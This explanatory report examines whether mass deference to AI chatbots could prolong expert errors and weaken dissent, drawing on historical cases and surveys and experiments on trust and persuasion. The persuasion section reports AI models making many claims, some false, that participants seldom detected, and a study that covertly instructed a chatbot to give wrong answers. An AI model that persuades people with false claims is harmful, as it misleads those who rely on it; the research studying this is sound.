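# The risk that widespread deference to AI entrenches expert error and suppresses dissent

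## The argument and its terms

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Hundreds of millions of people now consult them about their health, their homework and the news. On factual questions, the models tend to give the position of a recognised institution, such as a health agency or a professional association. This usually serves people well because such institutions are usually right, but some researchers worry about the cases where they are wrong. If most people hear the same official answer from a handful of models, a mistake in that answer might last longer than it used to, and people who notice it might find it harder to be heard.

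A past error shows how this could happen. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of babies at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until the age of three. Suppose chatbots like today's had existed in 2003. A pregnant patient with a family history of allergy asks one model when her child may eat peanut butter. A nursing student preparing for an exam asks a second model the same question, and a journalist writing about school lunches asks a third. All three get the Academy's advice. The patient later reads the same advice in the journalist's article and becomes more confident in it. But the advice was wrong. The Academy withdrew it in 2008 for lack of evidence, and in 2015 the LEAP trial, which followed 640 high-risk infants to the age of five, found that eating peanut from infancy cut peanut allergy by about four fifths.

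### Who defers to whom

For the Academy's mistake to reach the patient through a chatbot, the model had to repeat the Academy's position and the patient had to believe the model. Discussions of the subject often treat these two steps as one. *Model deference* is a model's practice of answering with the expert consensus or the institutional position. *User deference* is a person's acceptance of a model's answer without weighing the evidence. Either can occur alone. A model may recite official guidance to a reader who treats it as one opinion among several and asks her allergist anyway. Another reader may believe everything she reads from a chatbot that routinely contradicts health agencies, and so pick up a different set of mistakes. The two kinds of deference also require separate evidence, because a survey in which people say they trust chatbots does not show what chatbots answer, and a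 test in which models recite official guidance does not show that anyone believes it.

*Expert consensus* is wide agreement among the people who do research on a question. An *institutional position* is what an official or professional body states on it. The two usually coincide, but in March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, while many aerosol researchers, who study fine particles that hang in the air, thought it was. That July, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. A model that followed the WHO that summer would have given a different answer from one that followed the aerosol researchers. The definition of consensus is also hard to apply to this case, because many specialists in infection control sided with the WHO. Whether a consensus existed, and on which side, depended on whose research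 counted as research on the question.

A *dissenter* is someone who argues publicly against the expert consensus, whether right or wrong. Covering both cases is useful because contemporaries often cannot tell which dissenters are right. The term fits the aerosol researchers badly because they opposed an institution but were in the majority within their own field.

An answer can also report the *strength of consensus*, which is the share of relevant experts who agree, stated separately from the quality of the evidence. The peanut advice shows why the two need separating, because paediatricians in 2003 could have agreed almost unanimously on advice that no randomised trial had tested. An answer that tries too hard to be fair to dissenters risks *false balance*, which means presenting a small minority view as if it had about as much support as the majority view.

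### Why models repeat established positions

Models lean towards established positions for at least four reasons. A language model first learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, and a position that agencies, textbooks and newspapers repeat thousands of times will shape its predictions more than a dissenting paper that appears once. Companies then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and raters who are not specialists tend to favour answers that match what they have already heard or can confirm on an official page. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. ChatGPT does so for questions about health and finance, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, and where search engines rank large official sites near the top, the model has mostly official text to summarise. Finally,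 a company that fears lawsuits or bad press has reason to steer its model towards recognised authorities on medicine or elections. Web search probably matters most for recent topics, and the original training text for older ones.

### How many people ask

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and about 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to figures from its maker, OpenAI, in IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Its largest rivals, Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant, have each reached about a billion monthly users, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, but monthly counts run higher than weekly ones for the same level of use. An OpenAI product manager has claimed that ChatGPT handles one search-like query for every five that Google handles. OpenAI has not explained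 how it made that comparison, and the Free Press Journal also cited a lower outside estimate of about 12 per cent, from mid-2025 data.

Surveys can show how many people in a given population use chatbots, and for what, which company totals do not. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and roughly a quarter of all adults used them every day. Use was concentrated in ChatGPT, which 44 per cent of adults used, and Gemini, which about a quarter used. About one in ten or fewer used each of Grok, Claude and Character.ai. Six in ten adults said that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. That is more than the share who use chatbots, so some people must be getting answers from a model without opening a chatbot.

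The most striking figures are for health. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34 per cent reported using chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). A quarter of adults used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15 per cent to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among the health users, 47 per cent called the information extremely or very helpful and another 48 per cent somewhat helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of deference, because people can find an answer helpful and still check it. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four weekly users worldwide ask about healthcare, out of more than 800 million at the time, and that over 40 million people ask on any given day. A second OpenAI figure from the same month, over 230 million people a week,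 also includes questions about wellness (NDTV, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health Can Be Linked With Medical Records, Wellness Apps*, 2026).

News is a smaller use of chatbots so far. Thirteen per cent of US adults told Pew that they get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on surveys in dozens of countries, found that 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and that only 1 per cent called AI their main source. But a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is, so a model's answer can affect which other sources a person believes.

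### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Many people accept the answers that a few AI models give.
2. The models give much the same answers, and those answers follow institutions.
3. Some of the answers are wrong.
4. The correction of a wrong answer depends on dissent and fresh evidence.
5. Deference on a large scale weakens both.

Therefore expert errors last longer than they otherwise would.

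The name for that outcome is *entrenchment*: a mistaken view lasting longer than it would have without AI deference.

The usage figures support only part of premise 1. They show that many people ask chatbots questions and that a few models receive most of those questions, but not that people accept the answers. They also show that about half of American adults still do not use chatbots.

Premise 2 matters because of *correlated error*, the tendency of different sources or people to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction. The patient in the peanut example relied on her chatbot and a newspaper article, but the article came from another chatbot with the same answer. The *effective number of sources* is the number of fully independent sources that would be as informative as a given set of correlated ones. The patient counted two sources, but the effective number was close to one.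 A related quantity is *epistemic diversity*, the variety of distinct claims about the world in a body of answers or texts. Low diversity is harmless if the one surviving claim is true, but if it is false, a reader who looks for a second opinion will not find one.

Hardly anyone would deny premise 3, but how much the conclusion matters depends heavily on how often the answers are wrong and on which questions.

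The peanut story illustrates premise 4. Researchers noticed that Jewish children in Britain had about ten times the rate of peanut allergy of Jewish children in Israel, where babies commonly eat a peanut snack. Some of them doubted the official advice enough to test it. A funder then had to pay for the trial, and several hundred families had to enrol their infants knowing that half the infants would eat a food that official advice had told families like theirs to avoid.

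Premise 5 amounts to the claim that widespread deference would have made some of those steps harder. Parents whose chatbots had all repeated the official advice might have refused to enrol. A reviewer who checked the grant proposal against a model might have thought the question was settled. The journalist's article, and thousands like it, would have become training text for later models and made the advice look better supported than it was. This last mechanism is a *feedback loop*, in which models learn from human text, influence what people write, and then learn from that text again.

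Premise 5 is also the easiest of the five to doubt. A small group of specialists overturned the peanut advice while millions of parents were still following it, so a deferential public did not prevent the correction. The argument seems to need either deference among the people who correct errors, such as researchers, funders, journal editors and trial volunteers, or a public so sure of the official answer that those people lose money or standing when they question it. Counts of weekly users do not measure either condition.

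### What "otherwise" commits the argument to

The word "otherwise" in the conclusion makes the argument a comparison with what people would do without AI. A pregnant woman in 2003 would have asked her paediatrician rather than weigh the immunological evidence herself, and the paediatrician would very likely have given her the Academy's advice. Her friends' paediatricians would have done the same. The error was uniform and tied to institutions before any language model existed, and it lasted for years. To blame AI for entrenchment, one has to show that it adds something to people's existing deference to doctors, schools and newspapers.

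AI could even make some errors shorter-lived. For most people, an error lasts *D* + *S*, where *D* is the time experts and institutions take to discover and admit the mistake, and *S* is the time the correction then takes to spread through the population. Premises 4 and 5 concern *D*. Deference to AI may well reduce *S*, because a chatbot that searches the web can give the new guidance to every parent within days, while a busy doctor may repeat the old advice for years. The conclusion follows only if *D* grows by more than *S* shrinks. That could easily be true of a scientific error that takes decades to uncover and false of a routine change in guidelines.

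Even if deference entrenches error, it may not be bad on the whole. Someone could grant that it prolongs a few errors and still favour it because they think it spreads far more truths to people who would otherwise have picked up rumours.

Several authors have made this argument or a similar one. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) defend its most extreme form in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, in which the exchange between models and users ends in *lock-in*, where a population holds a belief so firmly that contrary evidence no longer shifts it. University of Copenhagen researchers who compared 27 models warn of a "knowledge collapse", in which the range of information narrows as new models learn from the output of old ones (described by the Polish site Interia Geekweek in *1,2 mld osób korzysta z ChatGPT tygodniowo*). The argument as set out here is more modest than lock-in, since an error counts as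 entrenched even if deference only makes it last twelve years instead of ten.

On the other side, the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch argued in March 2026 that chatbots may resemble radio and television, which favoured elites and experts (quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). The writer Dan Williams, from whom Burn-Murdoch took the word "technocratising" for this effect, also defends AI as supporting expertise. Burn-Murdoch's argument implies much of premise 2, because a medium that favours experts will spread their mistakes along with their knowledge. He differs from the proponents mainly in comparing chatbots with social media, where radical and anti-establishment voices gain the most. The Copenhagen researchers instead compared models with a web search, which returned more varied information than any of the models did.

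## How expert consensus goes wrong and gets corrected

Premise 3 is that some institutional answers are wrong, and premise 4 is that correcting them takes dissent and new evidence. Both are about experts rather than chatbots, so we can test them against the history of science. In each case below, expert opinion could have changed because dissenters argued against it, because someone produced new evidence, or because older researchers retired and younger ones replaced them. The physicist Max Planck thought generational change was the main cause, writing that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

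### Stomach ulcers

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on acid, though some also blamed stress or an anxious personality. They prescribed antacids or cut the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion. Both treatments brought relief, which seemed to confirm the theory. Most doctors also believed that bacteria could not live in stomach acid.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. Barry Marshall, a junior doctor, joined him, and in 1982 they grew the organism, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the laboratory. They came to believe that it caused ulcers. Marshall's first attempt to present the work was rejected. *Delayed gratification* reports that when he next presented it, at a workshop in Brussels, microbiologists started projects to look for the bacterium while many gastroenterologists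 scoffed. One of the sceptics, Walter Peterson, later told Good Morning America that Marshall had come across as a zealot. The Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling* describes how Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in July 1984. He developed gastritis but no ulcer, so the experiment showed that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach but not that it caused ulcers.

Over the following years, trials on patients settled the question by showing that ulcers usually came back after a course of acid-reducing drugs but rarely came back once antibiotics had cleared the infection. In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) concluded, in *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease*, that infected ulcer patients need antimicrobial drugs as well as acid-reducing ones. The mistake had also left a cause of cancer untreated. The World Health Organization's cancer agency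 classified the bacterium as a carcinogen that same year, and the review *Managing dangerous liaisons* attributes to it roughly 80 per cent of cases of gastric adenocarcinoma, the main stomach cancer. The correction came ten years after Marshall and Warren's main paper, soon enough that most of the sceptics were still practising and had to change their own minds. New evidence persuaded them, and it took two dissenters to start collecting it.

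It is less clear why the error lasted so long before 1979. The usual explanation is a 1954 paper by Eddy Palmer, a leading American gastroenterologist, who reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people but used a staining method that could not show this kind of bacterium. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, adds that accepted physiology made a sterile stomach plausible, and that drug companies had little interest in replacing long-term antacids with one course of antibiotics. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature of the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier bacteriologists had attributed ulcers to the wrong microbes, and nobody could reproduce their results. Doctors still occasionally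 saw bacteria in stomachs but dismissed them as accidental or as a consequence of the ulcer.

This revision weakens the case as an example of one authority misleading a whole field, which is how the philosopher Kevin Zollman used it in his work on scientific networks. The revised account is arguably more worrying for anyone trying to spot such errors, because ordinary failed experiments misled the field and critics had no single bad study to attack.

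### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. Most geologists believed continents did not move. Wegener pointed to the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America, to matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and to traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now hot. His opponents explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean.

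They also objected, with good reason, that Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak. Wegener also thought that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when continents move by centimetres. Several leading American geologists attacked the theory at a symposium in New York in 1926, and Wegener died on the Greenland ice four years later. A minority continued to support the theory, including Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain. Holmes suggested that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents, which was roughly right, but he had no way to test it.

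The test of continental drift came from the sea floor. Surveys after the Second World War found stripes of alternating magnetism in the seabed. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time, and then moves outwards. The Canadian geologist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper. In 1966 researchers published a survey line across a South Pacific ridge, which showed that the stripes on one side mirrored those on the other almost exactly. By about 1970 most geologists accepted that continents move.

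Most of the profession changed its mind within a few years, too quickly for retirements to explain, although Jeffreys held out until he died in 1989. Wegener, a dissenter, had proposed the hypothesis half a century earlier but persuaded few people. The decisive survey came from the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York, whose director, Maurice Ewing, doubted that continents moved. Evidence can therefore correct an error even when the people who collect it are not dissenters.

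### Airborne spread of COVID-19

The dispute over whether COVID-19 was airborne lasted about a year and depended largely on evidence that already existed. When the WHO denied in March 2020 that it was, it was following a long-standing rule in infection control that most respiratory diseases spread through droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, and only a few, such as measles and tuberculosis, spread through fine particles that linger in the air. Official guidance put the dividing line at five micrometres, but aerosol physicists knew that much larger particles can float. The figure seems to have come from research on tuberculosis, which has to get deep into the lungs to infect someone, and only very small particles get that far.

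The dissenters also pointed to outbreaks that droplets explained badly. After 61 people attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March 2020, 53 fell ill and two died. Sceptics could answer that the singers had also sat close together and shared snacks. The dissenters complained that officials demanded direct proof of airborne spread while accepting droplet spread on much weaker evidence. The physicist Lidia Morawska and others pressed the WHO about airborne spread in April and made their case public in the July open letter. Within days the WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In the spring of 2021 the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revised their public guidance to include it.

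Further outbreaks and laboratory work strengthened the case during that year, but no single result settled it. Argument mattered more here than in the other two cases. Unlike Marshall, many of the people arguing were senior professors with an established science behind them, yet they still needed about a year to change advice that affected ventilation and masks in every school and hospital.

### The dissenters who denied that HIV causes AIDS

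Peter Duesberg had better credentials than Marshall did in 1984. He was a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless. He blamed AIDS on recreational drugs, and later also on the HIV drug AZT. Kary Mullis, who won the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, also doubted that HIV caused AIDS.

Researchers could test Peter Duesberg's claim that HIV does not cause AIDS by studying people with haemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. In Britain, by the early 1990s, infected patients with severe haemophilia were dying at about ten times the rate of uninfected patients. From 1996, combinations of drugs that attack HIV sharply reduced deaths from AIDS. The evidence supported the consensus that HIV causes AIDS, but the dissent still did harm. President Thabo Mbeki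 of South Africa invited Duesberg and other dissenters onto an advisory panel in 2000, and his government delayed treatment programmes. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

Miller observes that mainstream scientists marginalise the remaining HIV dissenters, who find it extremely hard to challenge the majority. Gastroenterologists treated Marshall similarly. Rejection by a profession is therefore poor evidence of whether a dissenter is right. The two cases differed in how the dissenters' claims fared when other people tested them.

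### How often trials overturn medical practice

Four cases cannot show how often experts are wrong. For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues tried to count such errors by reading ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 1,344 articles that tested a medical practice, only 363 tested one already in use. The established practice was no better than a lesser treatment in 146 of those, better in 138, and the other 79 were inconclusive. The reversals covered drugs, procedures and screening tests, and the team found no class of practice without them, according to HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common*.

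The review's 40 per cent figure is the share of reversals among tests of existing practices published in one journal. It does not support the common summary, given in Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013), that about 40 per cent of current medical practices may be ineffective. The tested practices are not a representative sample, because researchers seldom pay for a trial of a treatment that nobody doubts, and journals tend to publish surprising results. Dividing the 146 reversals by all 1,344 articles gives 11 per cent, but that is no better as an error rate, since most of those articles tested new treatments.

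Still, the review shows that doctors across many parts of medicine had adopted many practices that did not work, which is all premise 3 requires. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, because a review of published trials can find only the errors that trials exposed, and it cannot show whether anyone had to fight to get those trials started.

### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

Planck's remark about opponents dying can be tested. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) point out in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. But revolutions are rare, and resisting one soon puts a scientist at a disadvantage. They looked instead at everyday research in the life sciences.

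"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studies 452 elite scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. It compares 3,076 small subfields in which they had worked, defined by the topics of papers rather than by citations, with about 31,000 similar subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The extra papers came mostly from people new to the subfield, drew on newer ideas, and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

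The stars were seldom in a position to block anyone directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge prominent figures, since the newcomers arrived mainly in the subfields of the most accomplished stars. A star's surviving collaborators also seem to have been able to keep outsiders away when they had influence over grants.

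This is useful evidence for premise 5 because it suggests that a dominant presence can discourage competitors without suppressing them. It is weaker evidence about whether errors survive, since the newcomers' papers did not necessarily contradict the subfield's accepted views. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, so other subfields lost the work that these gained. Azoulay and colleagues call the effect on social welfare ambiguous, partly because gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared assumptions.

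### Mill's argument against silencing opinions

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that silencing an opinion robs the people who reject it even more than the people who hold it. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct their error, and if it is false, they lose the clearer understanding of their own true belief that comes from defending it. Mill also thought that most disputed opinions contain part of the truth that the majority view lacks.

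Mill's point about false opinions bears most directly on user deference. He argued that someone who has never heard the case against a belief cannot properly say why it is true, and holds it as a "dead dogma". The HIV dispute gives him some support, since health agencies and scientists answered Duesberg by setting out the evidence in detail for the public. But South Africans who died because they lacked treatment gained nothing from the debate. Mill could reply that he was defending the freedom to argue, not a government's decision to act on a bad argument.

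Mill thought that persecution sometimes defeats truth, but that truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it until it survives. The history of ulcers fits this well. Pathologists began describing bacteria in the stomach in the 1870s, but dismissed them for about a century before Warren looked again.

Mill's argument does not transfer easily to AI. He was writing about laws and social pressure, whereas a chatbot that gives the official answer silences nobody, because people can still read the dissenting paper. His argument applies to deference only to the extent that an unread opinion does as little good as a forbidden one. Mill partly supported that view, since he held that people should hear objections from those who actually believe them, not just in a teacher's summary.

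### When agreement indicates knowledge

Miller addresses how to decide today whether to trust a consensus, a problem on which Mill offers little help. He argues that agreement among experts is good evidence when the best explanation for it is that they know the answer. Sometimes a better explanation is that they share a bias, have misleading evidence, or are hiding their disagreements. Leading American geneticists hid theirs in a 1956 report on atomic radiation, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

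Miller proposes three conditions that a consensus can meet to varying degrees. *Social calibration* means that the experts share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so they really do agree about something. *Apparent consilience of evidence* means that different kinds of evidence all seem to support the view, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. *Social diversity* means that the people who agree have different backgrounds and interests.

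To show why varied evidence is not enough, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population and chemical studies both support it, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for all the studies. The evidence is still varied, yet the companies' money explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

These conditions separate sound consensus from mistaken consensus fairly well in the historical cases. The consensus on HIV rests on evidence from virology, population studies and drug trials, produced by researchers in many countries, some of them bitter rivals. The consensus on ulcers was weak on consilience, because doctors kept seeing bacteria and explaining them away. The WHO's position in early 2020 had little diversity behind it, because most of its advisers on the question came from infection control and few knew much about aerosols.

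This looks easier in hindsight than it was. A gastroenterologist in 1960 could have replied that the evidence did agree, that the bacteria were contaminants, and that earlier claims about infection had failed to replicate. Duesberg accused HIV researchers of ignoring evidence against their view. An outsider can use Miller's conditions to ask better questions, but she relies on the consensus because she lacks much of the expertise needed to answer them.

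### The dissenters people remember

Marshall and Wegener are famous because they were right. Most people who attacked the consensus of their day and were wrong are forgotten, so the well-known reversals are a badly biased sample for judging dissenters. In Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, plausibility, and Greek tragedy*, a reader objects to judging treatments by their biological plausibility, arguing that 300 years ago nobody would have used citrus fruit for scurvy. The example leaves out the remedies that failed. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind compared six treatments for scurvy, including vinegar, seawater and dilute sulphuric acid, and only the oranges and lemons clearly worked. Nobody has counted all dissenting claims, including the forgotten ones, so we don't know what proportion were right, but it is probably small.

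The bias affects premise 4 as well. Errors that experts corrected without a fight make poor stories, so the famous cases probably exaggerate how often correction depends on a rebel. Few people could name a hero for any of the 146 reversals in Prasad's review. On the other hand, errors that nobody has yet corrected cannot appear in the sample. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, and a disciplinary committee fined him for it ten years later. If Marshall and Warren had not proved the bacterial theory of ulcers soon after he died in 1980, people would still consider him a crank.

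Even if the objection is correct, it does not undermine premise 3, because the review of reversals does not depend on famous stories. But it does mean that Marshall's success doesn't make the next dissenter more credible. A patient in the late 1980s who always sided with dissenters against her doctors might have had her ulcer cured a few years early, but she might also have refused treatment for AIDS. For patients, then, the objection is a fairly strong argument for deference.

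That argument is much weaker for researchers and funders. A patient who believes a mistaken dissenter may die of it, whereas a laboratory that tests a mistaken claim usually loses only time and money. Even if only one dissenting claim in a hundred is right, some will be worth testing, as long as the test is cheap and the error would do serious harm. As with the peanut advice, correction can happen without a sceptical public, but it needs some researchers who will test a claim that most of their colleagues think is false, as the microbiologists in Brussels did.

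## Whether people accept what AI models tell them

Premise 1 is that many people accept the answers that a few AI models give. "Accept" could mean several things. The pregnant patient in the peanut example might have consulted a chatbot and ignored its answer. She might have trusted the answer but never needed to use it. She might have acted on it, keeping peanuts from her child for three years while wondering whether this was necessary. Or she might have formed a lasting belief that early exposure causes allergy, and repeated it to other parents long after the Academy had changed its advice. Commentators often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

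### What people say about trust

KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. About a third had used AI for health information in the past year, while 80 per cent had asked a health professional and 68 per cent had used a search engine. Of those who had used AI for physical health, 69 per cent trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18 per cent of those who had not. A single poll cannot show whether using chatbots builds trust or people who already trust them are more likely to use them.

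Gallup found much less trust. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that only 4 per cent of people who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy. According to PBS, about a third of recent users trust it strongly or "somewhat", another third distrust it, and the remaining third do neither. That neutral answer may explain part of the gap between the polls.

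KFF and Gallup also asked people what they did after using AI. In KFF's poll, 58 per cent of those who had used it for physical health said they followed up with a doctor, so roughly one in eight American adults used it and did not. Gallup estimates that 14 million of the roughly 66 million adults who have used AI for health have skipped a visit to a provider afterwards. Skipping a visit is better evidence of acceptance than a trust rating, but it is still ambiguous. Some people will have done so because a chatbot correctly told them that a rash was harmless. Others had little choice, since about a fifth of KFF's AI users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking a chatbot. The 58 per cent could also include people who checked with a doctor once and relied on the chatbot for the rest of the year. In a later KFF poll, most people who use AI or social media for health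 information were confident they could tell true from false, and few checked what they read with a doctor or another source.

### Following wrong answers

Experiments can show what people do when a chatbot is wrong, even if they don't notice the mistake and so couldn't report it in a survey. Shaw and Nave (*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026) ran three such experiments at the University of Pennsylvania with a total of 1,372 people. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", which is close to what this report means by user deference.

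The participants attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use ChatGPT, which was built into the questionnaire. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

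People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the chatbot's answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while people with a chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. People with a chatbot were also about 12 percentage points more confident in their answers than people working alone, although around half of the advice available to them was false.

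The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how much people deferred. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of unaided, and those working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Many people who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the wrong advice affected only people who read it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points. Shaw and Nave also could not see whether someone had thought about an answer before agreeing with it, so they counted everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered.

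In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice. In the third, participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This combination of money and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice, from 20.0 per cent in the control group to 42.3 per cent, though they still followed it most of the time. Parents who followed the peanut advice had a strong incentive to get it right but no feedback, because when a child developed an allergy they could not tell whether the advice had contributed.

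People also seem to defer less when they have already given their own answer. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the AI before thinking about the puzzle at all, which is probably closer to how people use chatbots for questions they know nothing about.

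Shaw and Nave tested each participant in a single session, with no follow-up, and few people ask chatbots to solve trick puzzles. A careful person can also check a puzzle with a minute's arithmetic, which isn't possible with advice about infant feeding, so people might defer more on expert questions than they did in the laboratory. But they might also take more care when their child's health is at stake.

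### Changing opinions

People can follow an AI's answer without believing it for long. The best evidence on lasting opinions comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

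The models moved people about 14 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the control group. The strongest human group, 56 elite debaters, moved people about 8 points. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. Coaching them on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap, but it disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a human.

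The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for a restricted one. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. One reason to think the result carries over to ordinary use is that a typical chatbot answer also contains many claims the reader cannot judge.

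In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people rated their opinions a second time, at a median of ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Earlier studies of AI persuasion had followed people for only one or two months, including a well-known experiment in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories.

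The setting also differed from ordinary use in ways that probably enlarged the effect. The researchers paid participants to keep talking and instructed the models to persuade, whereas a chatbot asked about peanuts has no such instruction. The positions were about policy, where people disagree over values as well as facts. Participants also did not know whether they were talking to a machine, but this may not have mattered much. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that telling readers a message was written by AI did not make it less persuasive.

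A model can also influence people who never asked it anything. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side, and their posts and answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested biased autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Attitudes moved about half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants did not notice the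 bias, and warning them about it made little difference.

One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with an assistant react to the ideas on the screen instead of searching their own memory for them. Autocomplete is closer to ordinary use than a 14-minute debate, since email programs and word processors already offer it. But the researchers deliberately biased the suggestions, and they measured attitudes in a survey after the writing task, so the effect may have faded as quickly as Hackenburg's did. The effect also falls outside user deference as defined here, because someone who rejects a suggestion but whose views still shift towards it has not accepted an answer.

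### Reasons to expect less deference

People judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, and the students on each side thought the study that supported their view was the better one. People seem to judge chatbots the same way. The Transmitter describes research published in *Science* in March 2026, in which participants placed more trust in models that affirmed their position and often called those models objective or fair. A person whose chatbot contradicts her on something she cares about may decide that it is biased.

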